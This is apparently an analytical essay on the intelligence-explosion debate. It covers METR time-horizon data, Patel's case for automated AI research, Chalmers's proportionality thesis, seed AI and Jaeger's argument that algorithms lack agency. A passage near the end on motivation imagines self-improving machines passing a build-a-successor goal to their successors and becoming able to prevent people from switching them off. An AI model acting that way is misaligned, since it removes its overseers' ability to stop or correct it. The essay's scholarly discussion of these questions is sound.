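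Models did less well on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the evaluation designs of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". The bar can't have been very high if no design was useful, but the improvement in a year is hard to dismiss.

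The trend in time horizons is real, but two statistical checks show that the horizons can be an imprecise measure of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) modelled the uncertainty in the human times in different ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Equal steps on the chart therefore don't always represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

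### Behind, or falling further behind?

AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still improve at them as fast as at other tasks. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. His best example is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the non-profit Redwood Research. Redwood compares the scores that models give each argument with those that experts give. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a benchmark of realistic legal work, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent in November.

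A year earlier, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had found something similar when it used rougher data to extend the measure to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels.

Todd's examples share a weakness. A task can be charted only if somebody has found a way to score it, so his examples leave out the tasks that are hardest to check. Experts must first score, say, a thousand arguments before a computer can compare a model's scores with theirs, which makes judging arguments close to a verifiable task. Todd would accept that his examples are easier to check, since he holds that verifiability is a matter of degree and that the usual training methods still work on fuzzier tasks, only more slowly.

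Data from real work are less encouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work, at an 80 per cent success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work followed the same curve with a delay, it would lag by about eighteen months at METR's pace, which fits Todd's "couple of years" fairly well.

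Naam, however, thinks the gap is growing, and this is the main point on which the two disagree. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant delay would suggest that checkable and fuzzy tasks share a core, while a widening gap would suggest that they are diverging. Four months of figures from one company can't settle which is right. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

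### The one task that might be enough

Patel makes an argument that doesn't depend on performance at fuzzy tasks improving on its own. He grants that current systems are narrow, saying that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. But he thinks AI research is much like mathematics, because it has plenty of measures that a computer can check. Its results are also general, since a better learning algorithm improves a model at many things at once.

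This argument replaces the doubtful premise about a common core with the premise that a machine very good at research could build one that is good at law and video editing. The first machine wouldn't need those skills itself.

Patel adds that AI research may suit machines better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a proof that teaches them nothing disappoints them. AI companies mostly want to know what works, so they don't mind running thousands of dull experiments if one of them makes training cheaper. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects superintelligence by 2030. He cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as evidence that the process has begun.

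Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had hidden the difficult part. Before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define it so that a machine can't raise it without doing what they wanted. She wrote that turning vague aims into exact targets is "most of the game of making AGI". It requires data and practice environments that capture the aim, and Patel had assumed that AI would produce those as well.

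### How well Patel's answers work

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) begins with an existing measure, the prediction loss on held-out text. Researchers set aside text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability the model assigns to each word that actually comes next. If it gives the right word a probability of one in eight, the loss for that word is 3 bits, and at one in four it's 2 bits. Averaging the loss over the whole text takes little computation, and the result is hard to cheat, provided that the text is new to the model.

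This answers Wu for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It works less well as a measure of general ability because the average gives every word equal weight. One wrong sign can invalidate a long proof but barely change the average. The result also depends on which text someone chooses for the test. If a model gets better at predicting code but worse at predicting letters of condolence, its average could improve or worsen depending on how much of each the test includes.

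Patel's other measures are closer to what Wu was asking for. One is how fast an AI can master a video game it has never seen, which people do far better than current AI. This is nearly Chollet's definition of intelligence, efficiency at learning new skills, and games have the advantage of built-in scoring. But a company that trained its models on thousands of games would improve their results on this test without necessarily making them better at learning anything else. The test remains valid only with a supply of new games unlike the old ones, and for now people make those. Patel also suggests measuring how long an AI takes to make much the same leap to general relativity that the DeepMind report imagined, but such a rare success would give researchers almost no feedback along the way.

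He then argues that good ideas in AI tend to spread by themselves. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat the record in machine translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text of every kind and generating images. Reasoning models started on school mathematics and simple code and are now useful much more widely. These are strong examples, but they are also the ideas that everyone remembers *because* they spread. Deep Blue's search methods beat a world champion but did not spread beyond chess. The gains from reasoning models did spread, but they remained largest where there was a way to check the answers, which is why GPT-6 is still not used to edit Patel's videos.

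Patel paid for research comparing public training data sets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, found that data accounted for more of the progress in the first stage of training. This seems to support Wu's claim that much of the progress comes from data. Patel replies that the data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else. An AI that could do machine-learning research could presumably do this too.

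The study weakens the claim that better data always takes slow, specialised human work. But it covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, a target that was never in doubt. Wu's objection is strongest for the later stage, in which a model learns to do things like manage a project or advise a client, and AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write exercises and marking schemes.

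METR's evaluation-design task comes closest to a direct test of Wu's claim, because designing an evaluation means defining a metric, and METR's researchers found nothing useful on that task. So for now the evidence favours Wu on what machines can do and Patel on which way they are moving. Patel could still be right even if AI never learns to invent new metrics, provided AI companies can get most of the way to general ability with the ones they already have. Separately, some philosophers think no formal system could learn to invent metrics, since the problem is ill-defined until somebody defines it.

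### What would count as evidence of transfer

A rising score on a fuzzy task isn't enough to show transfer. When GPT-6.2 does better at legal work than GPT-5.4, it could be because practice at mathematics made it a better reasoner in general, or because OpenAI paid lawyers to write legal exercises. Only the first would be transfer, and outsiders usually can't tell which it was.

AI companies could test this by training one model further on only mathematics and code, and measuring its performance before and after on work that was not part of the training, such as editing a film or planning a study. If its mathematics score rose by 30 points and its other scores by 20, there would be a good case that these skills share a common core. If the other scores rose by only 1, the training would have improved mathematics without bringing general intelligence much closer. To support Patel's version,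 an AI would have to find a new training method while trying to improve one measure, and that method would also have to improve measures nobody was targeting.

Outsiders can watch the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work. If Naam's figure of 33 falls over the next year while benchmark scores keep rising, ability is spreading. They can also watch whether METR starts using an evaluation that an AI designed.

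In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with tens of thousands of them, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. No company could prepare a model for every game, so beating whichever one a sceptic picked would be good evidence that a model's skills transfer to new tasks. It would be weaker evidence that the leap to superhuman intelligence is near, since Erdil expects all this and still gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

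## How is a machine supposed to start an intelligence explosion?

Patel's claim that a machine good enough at AI research could supply every other skill is a modern version of Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps that Good left out:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
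2. It can design a machine better than any that people can design.
3. It is itself a machine that people designed, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is more intelligent than its designer, so it is also a better designer, and the same reasoning applies again.

Good's argument doesn't depend on how any of these machines work. But it shows less than it seems to, because it doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, and the improvements might shrink to almost nothing. Good also wrote that the machine *could* design a better one, not that it would.

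### From human level to far beyond

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rebuilt the argument around three levels of machine intelligence:

- *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", such as wars, shortages or lack of interest.

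Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible. Emulating a brain means simulating it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He considers the brain a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey laws, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate one. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside and measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine that only seemed superintelligent would change the world just as much.

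He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. But our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and see that evolution had produced them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem, and Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on the paper.

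The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligences but isn't extendible, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation isn't extendible by itself either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But he thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Machine learning is the method that matters most now, since all of today's leading systems come from it.

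### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument but adds a minimum size for each gain. Chalmers lets δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough generations will produce superintelligence.

J. S. Hall points out that an intelligence able to build its own equal may not be able to improve itself without limit. To bridge this gap, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. So if one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as it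 takes to reach superintelligence.

Small differences in the size of the gains make a large difference to the result. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and every generation adds 10 per cent, the level after n generations is 1.1ⁿ, which grows without limit. If the first gain is instead half the starting level and every later gain is half the one before, the level is 2 − 1/2ⁿ, which never reaches 2.

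| Generation | Every generation adds 10% | Every gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.999 |
| 50 | 117 | just under 2 |

With steady gains of 10 per cent, the machines pass 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation and keep going. With halving gains, they improve for ever and never get beyond double the start. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses the halving case to show that endless self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. (The limit of double depends on the size of the first gain. In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and the total never gets more than about 21 per cent above the start.)

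The machine with halving gains is ahead for the first seven generations, so anyone who watched only those would probably misjudge which machine will end up ahead. A burst of rapid self-improvement is therefore poor evidence of an explosion unless we also know whether the gains are shrinking.

Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the starting level, the total eventually passes any number. But growth without limit isn't necessarily an explosion. Reaching 100 times the starting level this way would take about 10^43 generations, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

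Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller gains could reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every gain to be at least δ. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real gains would stay that large. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue and says the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad disputes that the gains would stay that large.

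Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing's brain was presumably not very different from anyone else's, yet he helped to design the computer, while most people design nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but the thesis is about designing minds, and the computers of Turing's day were useful machines that were not more intelligent than he was.

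A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at one of his talks tests the thesis better. It goes roughly like this: a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that being 10 per cent better at teaching doesn't make your pupils 10 per cent better at it, and that their brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different. The best answer is probably that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, while a designer can build a new one.

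Chalmers has a fallback in case intelligence does level off. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice.

The argument doesn't strictly depend on a single quantity called intelligence, either. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with more of it. Programming might be such an ability. An explosion in programming would matter to the rest of us only if other abilities, such as doing science, rose along with it, or if the resulting systems could build others that had those abilities. Patel is making much the same bet on AI research.

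### Seed AI

The machines in Chalmers's argument build successors, whereas Yudkowsky proposed a machine that rebuilds itself, which he called a seed AI. Its programmers design it from the start to understand, modify and improve its own code. At first they do nearly all the work, while the AI improves small parts of itself using simple measures of performance they supply. As it becomes more capable, it takes over more of the design, until it can continue without them. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need a fair amount of general intelligence before rewriting its own code did it much good.

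The idea depends on the difference between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. A student who learns twenty French words a day gets better at French. If the student also finds a way to memorise thirty words a day, and uses the time saved to look for a still better way, the rate of learning goes up too. Yudkowsky thinks that even the accelerating growth of human culture falls short of full self-improvement, because human brains have stayed much the same for fifty thousand years. A seed AI would change its equivalent of a brain. The distinction isn't completely sharp, since writing and the experimental method made people much better at finding things out without changing their brains.

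Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example of a program whose self-improvement soon stops. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and programmers can also apply it to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, but after a few more passes the gains stop, because the compiler has become faster without getting better at finding ways to make programs faster. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met this standard.

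Yudkowsky compares the process to climbing a ladder, where the question is whether the machine can find enough improvements at each rung to reach the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he calls the key issue the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind you get by using thought and computing power to improve minds. Chalmers asks a similar question with his proportionality thesis.

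### Walsh's objection

Walsh thinks the argument goes wrong at this distinction. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass us within 30 or 40 years, but he argues that proponents of the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had just made computers much better at recognising speech. The speech recognisers did nothing to improve deep learning, because that work was done by people, slowly and with difficulty.

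Walsh adds that people aren't much good at improving their own intelligence either. We find it far easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general. According to Chalmers, average IQ scores have been rising by only about three points a decade.

Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research, so if anything can improve intelligence, such a machine will. He still calls Walsh's objection "probably the strongest" of the six in Walsh's paper, because nobody has established that such improvement is possible.

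The reply is right about superintelligence, but Walsh was attacking an earlier step, from human-level AI to AI+, when there isn't yet a superintelligence to do the research. A better reply is that a human-level AI could do AI research about as well as human researchers, who do improve learning algorithms, however painfully. Thousands of copies could also work on the problem without sleeping. If that is right, what remains of the objection is that self-improvement may be slow, hard work for machines too.

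Walsh's example is also out of date. A speech recogniser can't write software, but current language models can, and some of what they write is used to build their successors. For these models, doing the task partly overlaps with improving the system. The overlap is only partial because research also involves deciding what to aim at, and METR found nothing useful among the evaluations that recent models designed.

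### Does a machine have to understand itself?

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a threshold that a system would have to cross before it could keep improving itself. The idea goes back to von Neumann, who was puzzled that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are. He concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity below which each machine builds a simpler one. Machines above that level can build others more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive".

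Von Neumann also worked out what a machine above the threshold could look like. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints, and a controller that runs the two in order. If it has a blueprint of itself, it can build a duplicate and attach a copy of the blueprint, so the duplicate can do the same.

Zhang and colleagues replace self-reproduction with self-simulation. Their imagined program does four things:

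1. It reads a complete description of its own code.
2. It simulates itself running, for up to T steps.
3. It scores the result with an evaluation function, V.
4. It rewrites its code with a modification function, M, and the new program begins again at step 1.

A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that a program can contain a complete description of itself, even though this might seem to require a description of the description, and so on. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f is the procedure "simulate this program, score it and rewrite it", then e is a program that simulates, scores and rewrites itself.

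Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-contained program needs a self-description of this sort to rewrite every part of itself deliberately. They conjecture that sustained self-improvement without human intervention needs one too. They find only fragments of this self-knowledge in current language models. A model can often judge how likely its answers are to be right, for example, but there is no good evidence that it can inspect its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are also far too many weights to fit into the text a model can take in at once. This limited self-knowledge may help explain why models that revise their own answers without outside feedback usually stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse.

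Such a threshold may not stop Good's machine, because people have built machines that beat them at chess without a complete description of a human brain. Good's machine could likewise build its successor by designing a training method and seeing what it produces. Chalmers made a similar point in reply to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that designing a superhuman mind requires complete self-knowledge. So the threshold is more of a problem for a seed AI that edits its own code than for human or machine researchers training a new system.

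Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee progress either. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can rewrite itself, but not that the new version will be better. Whoever writes the first program also supplies V, which determines what counts as better, so if V rewards short code, the program will make itself shorter.

### Who wants the next machine?

Good's step is only about ability. But a machine that could design its successor and never does so won't set off an explosion.

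Chalmers assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. *Situational* defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. *Motivational* defeaters are unwillingness to build the next system and efforts to prevent anyone from building it.

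The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he took the proviso to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". That would make the argument nearly empty, but the definition in Chalmers's paper is narrower. If human intelligence were close to the upper limit, or each gain were half the last, there would be no explosion, but the reason would be a false premise rather than a defeater.

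Still, the proviso matters a great deal, because Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may turn against the project as it gets closer, or ban it. A superhuman machine may not want a successor, because its designers made it that way or because it sees that a more intelligent rival isn't in its interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued building better ones might overcome this, but if it wasn't the first AI+, the others might stop it.

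Agency enters the argument through motivation. Each new generation requires a designer able to build it and someone or something that sets the designer to work. Chalmers tends to describe these as the same system, but they can be separate.

That someone could be a company. It would only have to want the next system, pay for it and give the order. An AI could do the designing, whether or not the AI wanted anything. Yampolskiy would call this indirect recursive self-improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes all the changes itself. He adds that this isn't really *self*-improvement while the human members of the team stay the same. That is fair, but the argument depends on a series of better and better machines, whatever we call the process.

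Companies and governments also have reason to keep wanting the next system, because somebody else might build it first. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government would try to prevent AI+ because of the risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, because trying to prevent it would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

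An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without technology bringing it about alone. How much a company's part in it matters depends on what "alone" excludes:

(a) *No living agency.* A company's wishes are the wishes of living people, so if a company drove the explosion, this would show that mechanisms have the necessary ability, but not that they could supply the motive. Somebody might give the first machine the goal of building a better one, and each machine might pass the goal on. That would be functional agency with no organismic agency behind it, and Chalmers's argument doesn't seem to require more. Some people go further and think that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to improve itself.

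(b) *No human direction.* A company that orders each new system and judges whether it is better than the last is directing the process, so technology isn't acting alone. If the company gave one order at the start and the machines went through 49 generations without further instructions, people would have chosen the goal but done very little else.

(c) *No growing supplies from outside.* Chalmers's conclusion assumes that the machines don't run short of resources, because he classes shortages as situational defeaters. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably also find new sources. His argument would work equally well if a company had to keep buying the machines more chips.

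The source of the motive would matter most if the company decided to stop. If each generation needs an order to build the next, the company can end the process by not giving one, although a rival might carry on. If the machines pass the goal on to their successors themselves, somebody would have to switch them off or remove the goal, and by then the machines might be better than anyone at preventing that.

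## Do machines lack the agency that living things have?

In Chalmers's argument, people can give a machine a goal, and the machine can pass it on to its successors. Some biologists and philosophers think such a goal would never be the machine's own. In their view, only living things set their own goals, nothing can be generally intelligent without doing so, and computers of the present kind never will. If they are right, there would be no generally intelligent machine to start the intelligence explosion.

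Jaeger (2023), a philosopher of biology, makes this case most fully in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He finds three differences between living things and algorithms: living things make themselves, their bodies and their code are inseparable, and they live in a world where most problems are not defined in advance.

### A cell makes itself

Self-manufacture, or autopoiesis, is easiest to see in a single free-living cell. Three processes keep it going:

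1. The cell turns nutrients into proteins, fats and nucleic acids. Enzymes, which are proteins folded into the right shape, drive these reactions.
2. A new protein starts as a loose chain and works only once it has folded. Folding needs the right acidity, salts and neighbouring molecules inside the cell.
3. A membrane keeps those conditions steady. It consists of fats from the first process, and it contains folded proteins that let some substances in and pump others out.

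Each process depends on the other two. Philosophers of biology call this mutual dependence organizational closure. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a circular organisation of "efficient causes", Aristotle's term for whatever makes something. A cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it produces all of its own efficient causes. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting more wax, but it doesn't produce its own wick.

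Jaeger thinks that the goals of living things come from this circle, because a cell has to keep working to exist. A program faces no comparable risk, since someone can erase it and reload it years later, and it will run exactly as before. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, add that a system that can't perish or suffer damage has no reason to act, which is why someone outside a program has to start it.

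Jaeger thinks a program can imitate autopoiesis, but only incompletely. Von Neumann, for example, designed patterns that reproduce themselves on a grid whose squares change according to simple rules. Jaeger points out that no current AI system is designed to imitate autopoiesis even partially. AI agents have since acquired memories that last from one session to the next, and they can use tools and adjust to the results. Rubin and colleagues call these feedback loops engineered approximations of closure. Information circulates through them, but they don't rebuild the chips, training procedure or power supply they need.

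### A tape that builds its own player

Engineers separate hardware from software so that one computer can run many programs and one program can run on many computers. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that copy and read the DNA, as if a cassette held the instructions for building the cassette player. The DNA's instructions are also incomplete, because an enzyme's final shape depends on conditions in the whole cell that no gene encodes. An algorithm, by contrast, affects the physical world only through motors, screens or people, and Jaeger stresses that somebody else has to supply them.

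One obvious remedy is to let the software control the factory that makes the hardware. Jaeger (2026) replies in *The Cyborg Myth* that another factory would then have to make that factory's machines, and so on forever, unless someone outside provides the first factory.

This regress is less damaging than it looks. Cells would face it too if every part needed a separate maker, but their parts make one another. Factories could in principle do the same. If robots dug the ore, made the chips, and built the power stations and more robots, every part would have a maker within the system. People would have to start the process, but no living cell started itself either, since each came from a parent cell.

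Nobody has come close to building an economy like that, although Forethought's "full-stack" explosion, in which AI takes over chip production, would be a step towards it. Jaeger considers metal and silicon too rigid for living organisation, but his case is only against computers as we now build them. He allows that minds could exist on very different chemistries from ours, and he predicted in 2023 that if AGI ever comes, it will come from a biological laboratory.

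### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger's third difference comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is well defined. Chess has more possible games than anyone could ever play, but it is a small world because the rules define which moves are legal and what counts as winning. In a large world, most problems are not well defined. If a shop is losing customers, the cause might be its prices, the new manager, the roadworks outside or something nobody has considered, so someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone can look for the best solution.

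Searching through the possible problems to choose one requires already knowing what is relevant, because the search is manageable only if it is limited to relevant problems. Jaeger and colleagues call the ability to overcome this difficulty relevance realization. They credit all organisms with it, even bacteria, which had to become able to tell food from poison before they could do anything useful about either.

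AI researchers have known a version of this difficulty since the 1960s as the frame problem, the question of how a machine can tell which of countless facts matter to its task. Jaeger thinks nothing can matter to a machine, because it has nothing at stake. Cindy Wu made a similar objection to Patel, that somebody has to define the target first, though she was writing about AI research rather than life.

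### From the cell to superintelligence

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Only a system that makes itself can have goals of its own.
2. Algorithms on present-day computers don't make themselves.
3. So they have no goals of their own.
4. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.
5. So these algorithms can't be generally intelligent.
6. A superintelligence would have to be at least generally intelligent, so they can't be superintelligent either.

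The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Jaeger calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth", though elsewhere in the same paper he makes the weaker claim that AGI is extremely unlikely within the current framework. His confidence rests on a logical argument rather than experiments. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an interview on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, he said that the abilities in question are logically inconsistent with how these machines are designed. A good benchmark result therefore can't refute him directly.

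### Is it true by definition?

Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. It has seven parts: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks that only the first three can be fully formalized, and that AI deals only with those.

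If general intelligence is defined to include goal-setting, a machine without its own goals is not generally intelligent, however much it can do. People who expect a leap to superhuman intelligence mostly leave goal-setting out of their definitions. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environments supply the goals, and Good required only that a machine surpass us at every intellectual activity. Choosing goals is arguably such an activity, but so is designing a machine to somebody else's specification, which is the one Good's argument needed. Jaeger and Good could therefore both be right, because they use "intelligence" to mean different things.

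Jaeger has heard the complaint that this is only semantics and that the conclusion was settled in advance. He told Brain Inspired that concepts are tools for particular tasks, and that his task is to understand living things. He added that people began equating intelligence with problem solving only around the Second World War, whereas Condorcet and Charles Babbage had thought of rationality mainly as good judgement. He accepted that AI researchers may be satisfied with something that behaves like the real thing, but said it would still not be the real thing.

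That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a concept chosen for understanding bacteria may be poorly suited to forecasting what machines will do. A system that only behaved like a designer of machines, without agency in this sense, could still design the next machine.

The argument isn't only about definitions, however, because we can observe whether a machine copes with ill-defined situations. If nothing can do so without having goals of its own, we should see machines fail, whatever anyone means by intelligence. The difference between small and large worlds therefore matters more to the argument than the definition of intelligence does.

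Here Jaeger seems to confuse a language model's calculations with the problems it works on. Every step the model takes is a well-defined calculation on numbers, but that doesn't make the problems well defined. "Why are my customers leaving?" is still a vague question when a shopkeeper types it into a chatbot. The chatbot can respond with questions about the prices and the roadworks, suggest other causes and propose a way to tell them apart. It may do this badly, but not because its arithmetic is exact.

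In the interview with Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that the meaning in what these systems do comes from the people who select the data, set the training targets and write the prompts. He is largely right about the source, but a borrowed sense of what is relevant may still be good enough to work with. People also get much of theirs from parents, teachers and colleagues.

METR's test of whether models can design new evaluations is probably the closest thing to a measurement. Jaeger would expect the models to fail it, as they did, but their improvement within a year would be odd if they were incapable in principle. Jaeger also told Brain Inspired that there had been "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. That is hard to believe now that chatbots can work out that the pen in Bar-Hillel's story is a playpen, unless only solutions found by living things count.

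### Whose goal is it?

The premise that only self-making systems can have their own goals is also open to doubt. Jaeger explains well how self-manufacture could give a system goals, but does less to show that nothing else could. Human goals can also end up far removed from survival. A mathematician may spend thirty years on one conjecture, even though spending some of that time on exercise would probably help them live longer. If evolution, upbringing and accident can turn a drive to survive into a goal like that, we can infer little about what a goal can become from where it came from.

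Organisms didn't choose their first goals either. Jaeger and colleagues explain that bacteria can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations. Bacteria that swam away from sugar left fewer descendants. Reinforcement learning also works by trial and error, but Jaeger and colleagues consider its "reward" only a metaphor, because the target comes from outside.

Two differences remain between a bacterium and a language model. No one designed the bacterium with a target in mind, and it benefits from reaching the sugar, while the model gains nothing from a right answer. Both are good reasons to say that the goal belongs to the bacterium but not to the model. It is much less clear that they affect how well anything pursues a goal. For example, an engineer whose boss wants a faster chip can design one as good as an engineer who thought of the project alone.

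Jaeger could answer that the engineer uses a living person's judgement all day to decide what to try and what to ignore. This is a better objection because it concerns how the work is done, not whose goal it serves. But it depends on whether machines can judge what is relevant, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anyone satisfied with functional agency will also say that a machine can choose good intermediate goals even if the final goal is not its own.

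### Engine blocks and coconuts

A companion argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) relies on the idea of an affordance, a possible use that a thing has for a particular agent in a particular situation. A screwdriver is for driving screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, with bottles in its cylinders, and you can crack a coconut on one of its corners.

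The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the goals, abilities and situation of whoever uses it, and these keep changing.
2. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. Nothing about being a good paperweight implies being good for coconuts.
3. An algorithm can work only with what is in its starting description of the world or follows from it.
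4. So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use, whereas organisms do so all the time.
5. General intelligence requires discovering new uses, so no algorithm can have it.

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has no tool except an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it might find out that the block is hard and has sharp corners, and that the block can move to the left. But it would have no way to know that only the first of these facts is useful. If the solution takes several such discoveries, no single one would show that the robot is getting closer, so it can succeed only by luck.

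This is a good argument against the planning programs that Roli and colleagues discuss, in which an engineer enters every fact and rule. Such a program will find the coconut solution only if the engineer has specified that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hard, sharp things break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.

Learning systems don't need a list of uses, or even that list of facts. A language model learns from ordinary text that engine blocks are metal, that metal is hard and that people open nuts by hitting them against hard things. It can combine these facts when somebody asks about a coconut. The robot in the example is stuck mainly because it knows almost nothing. A person who had never encountered a hard object would also have to rely on luck.

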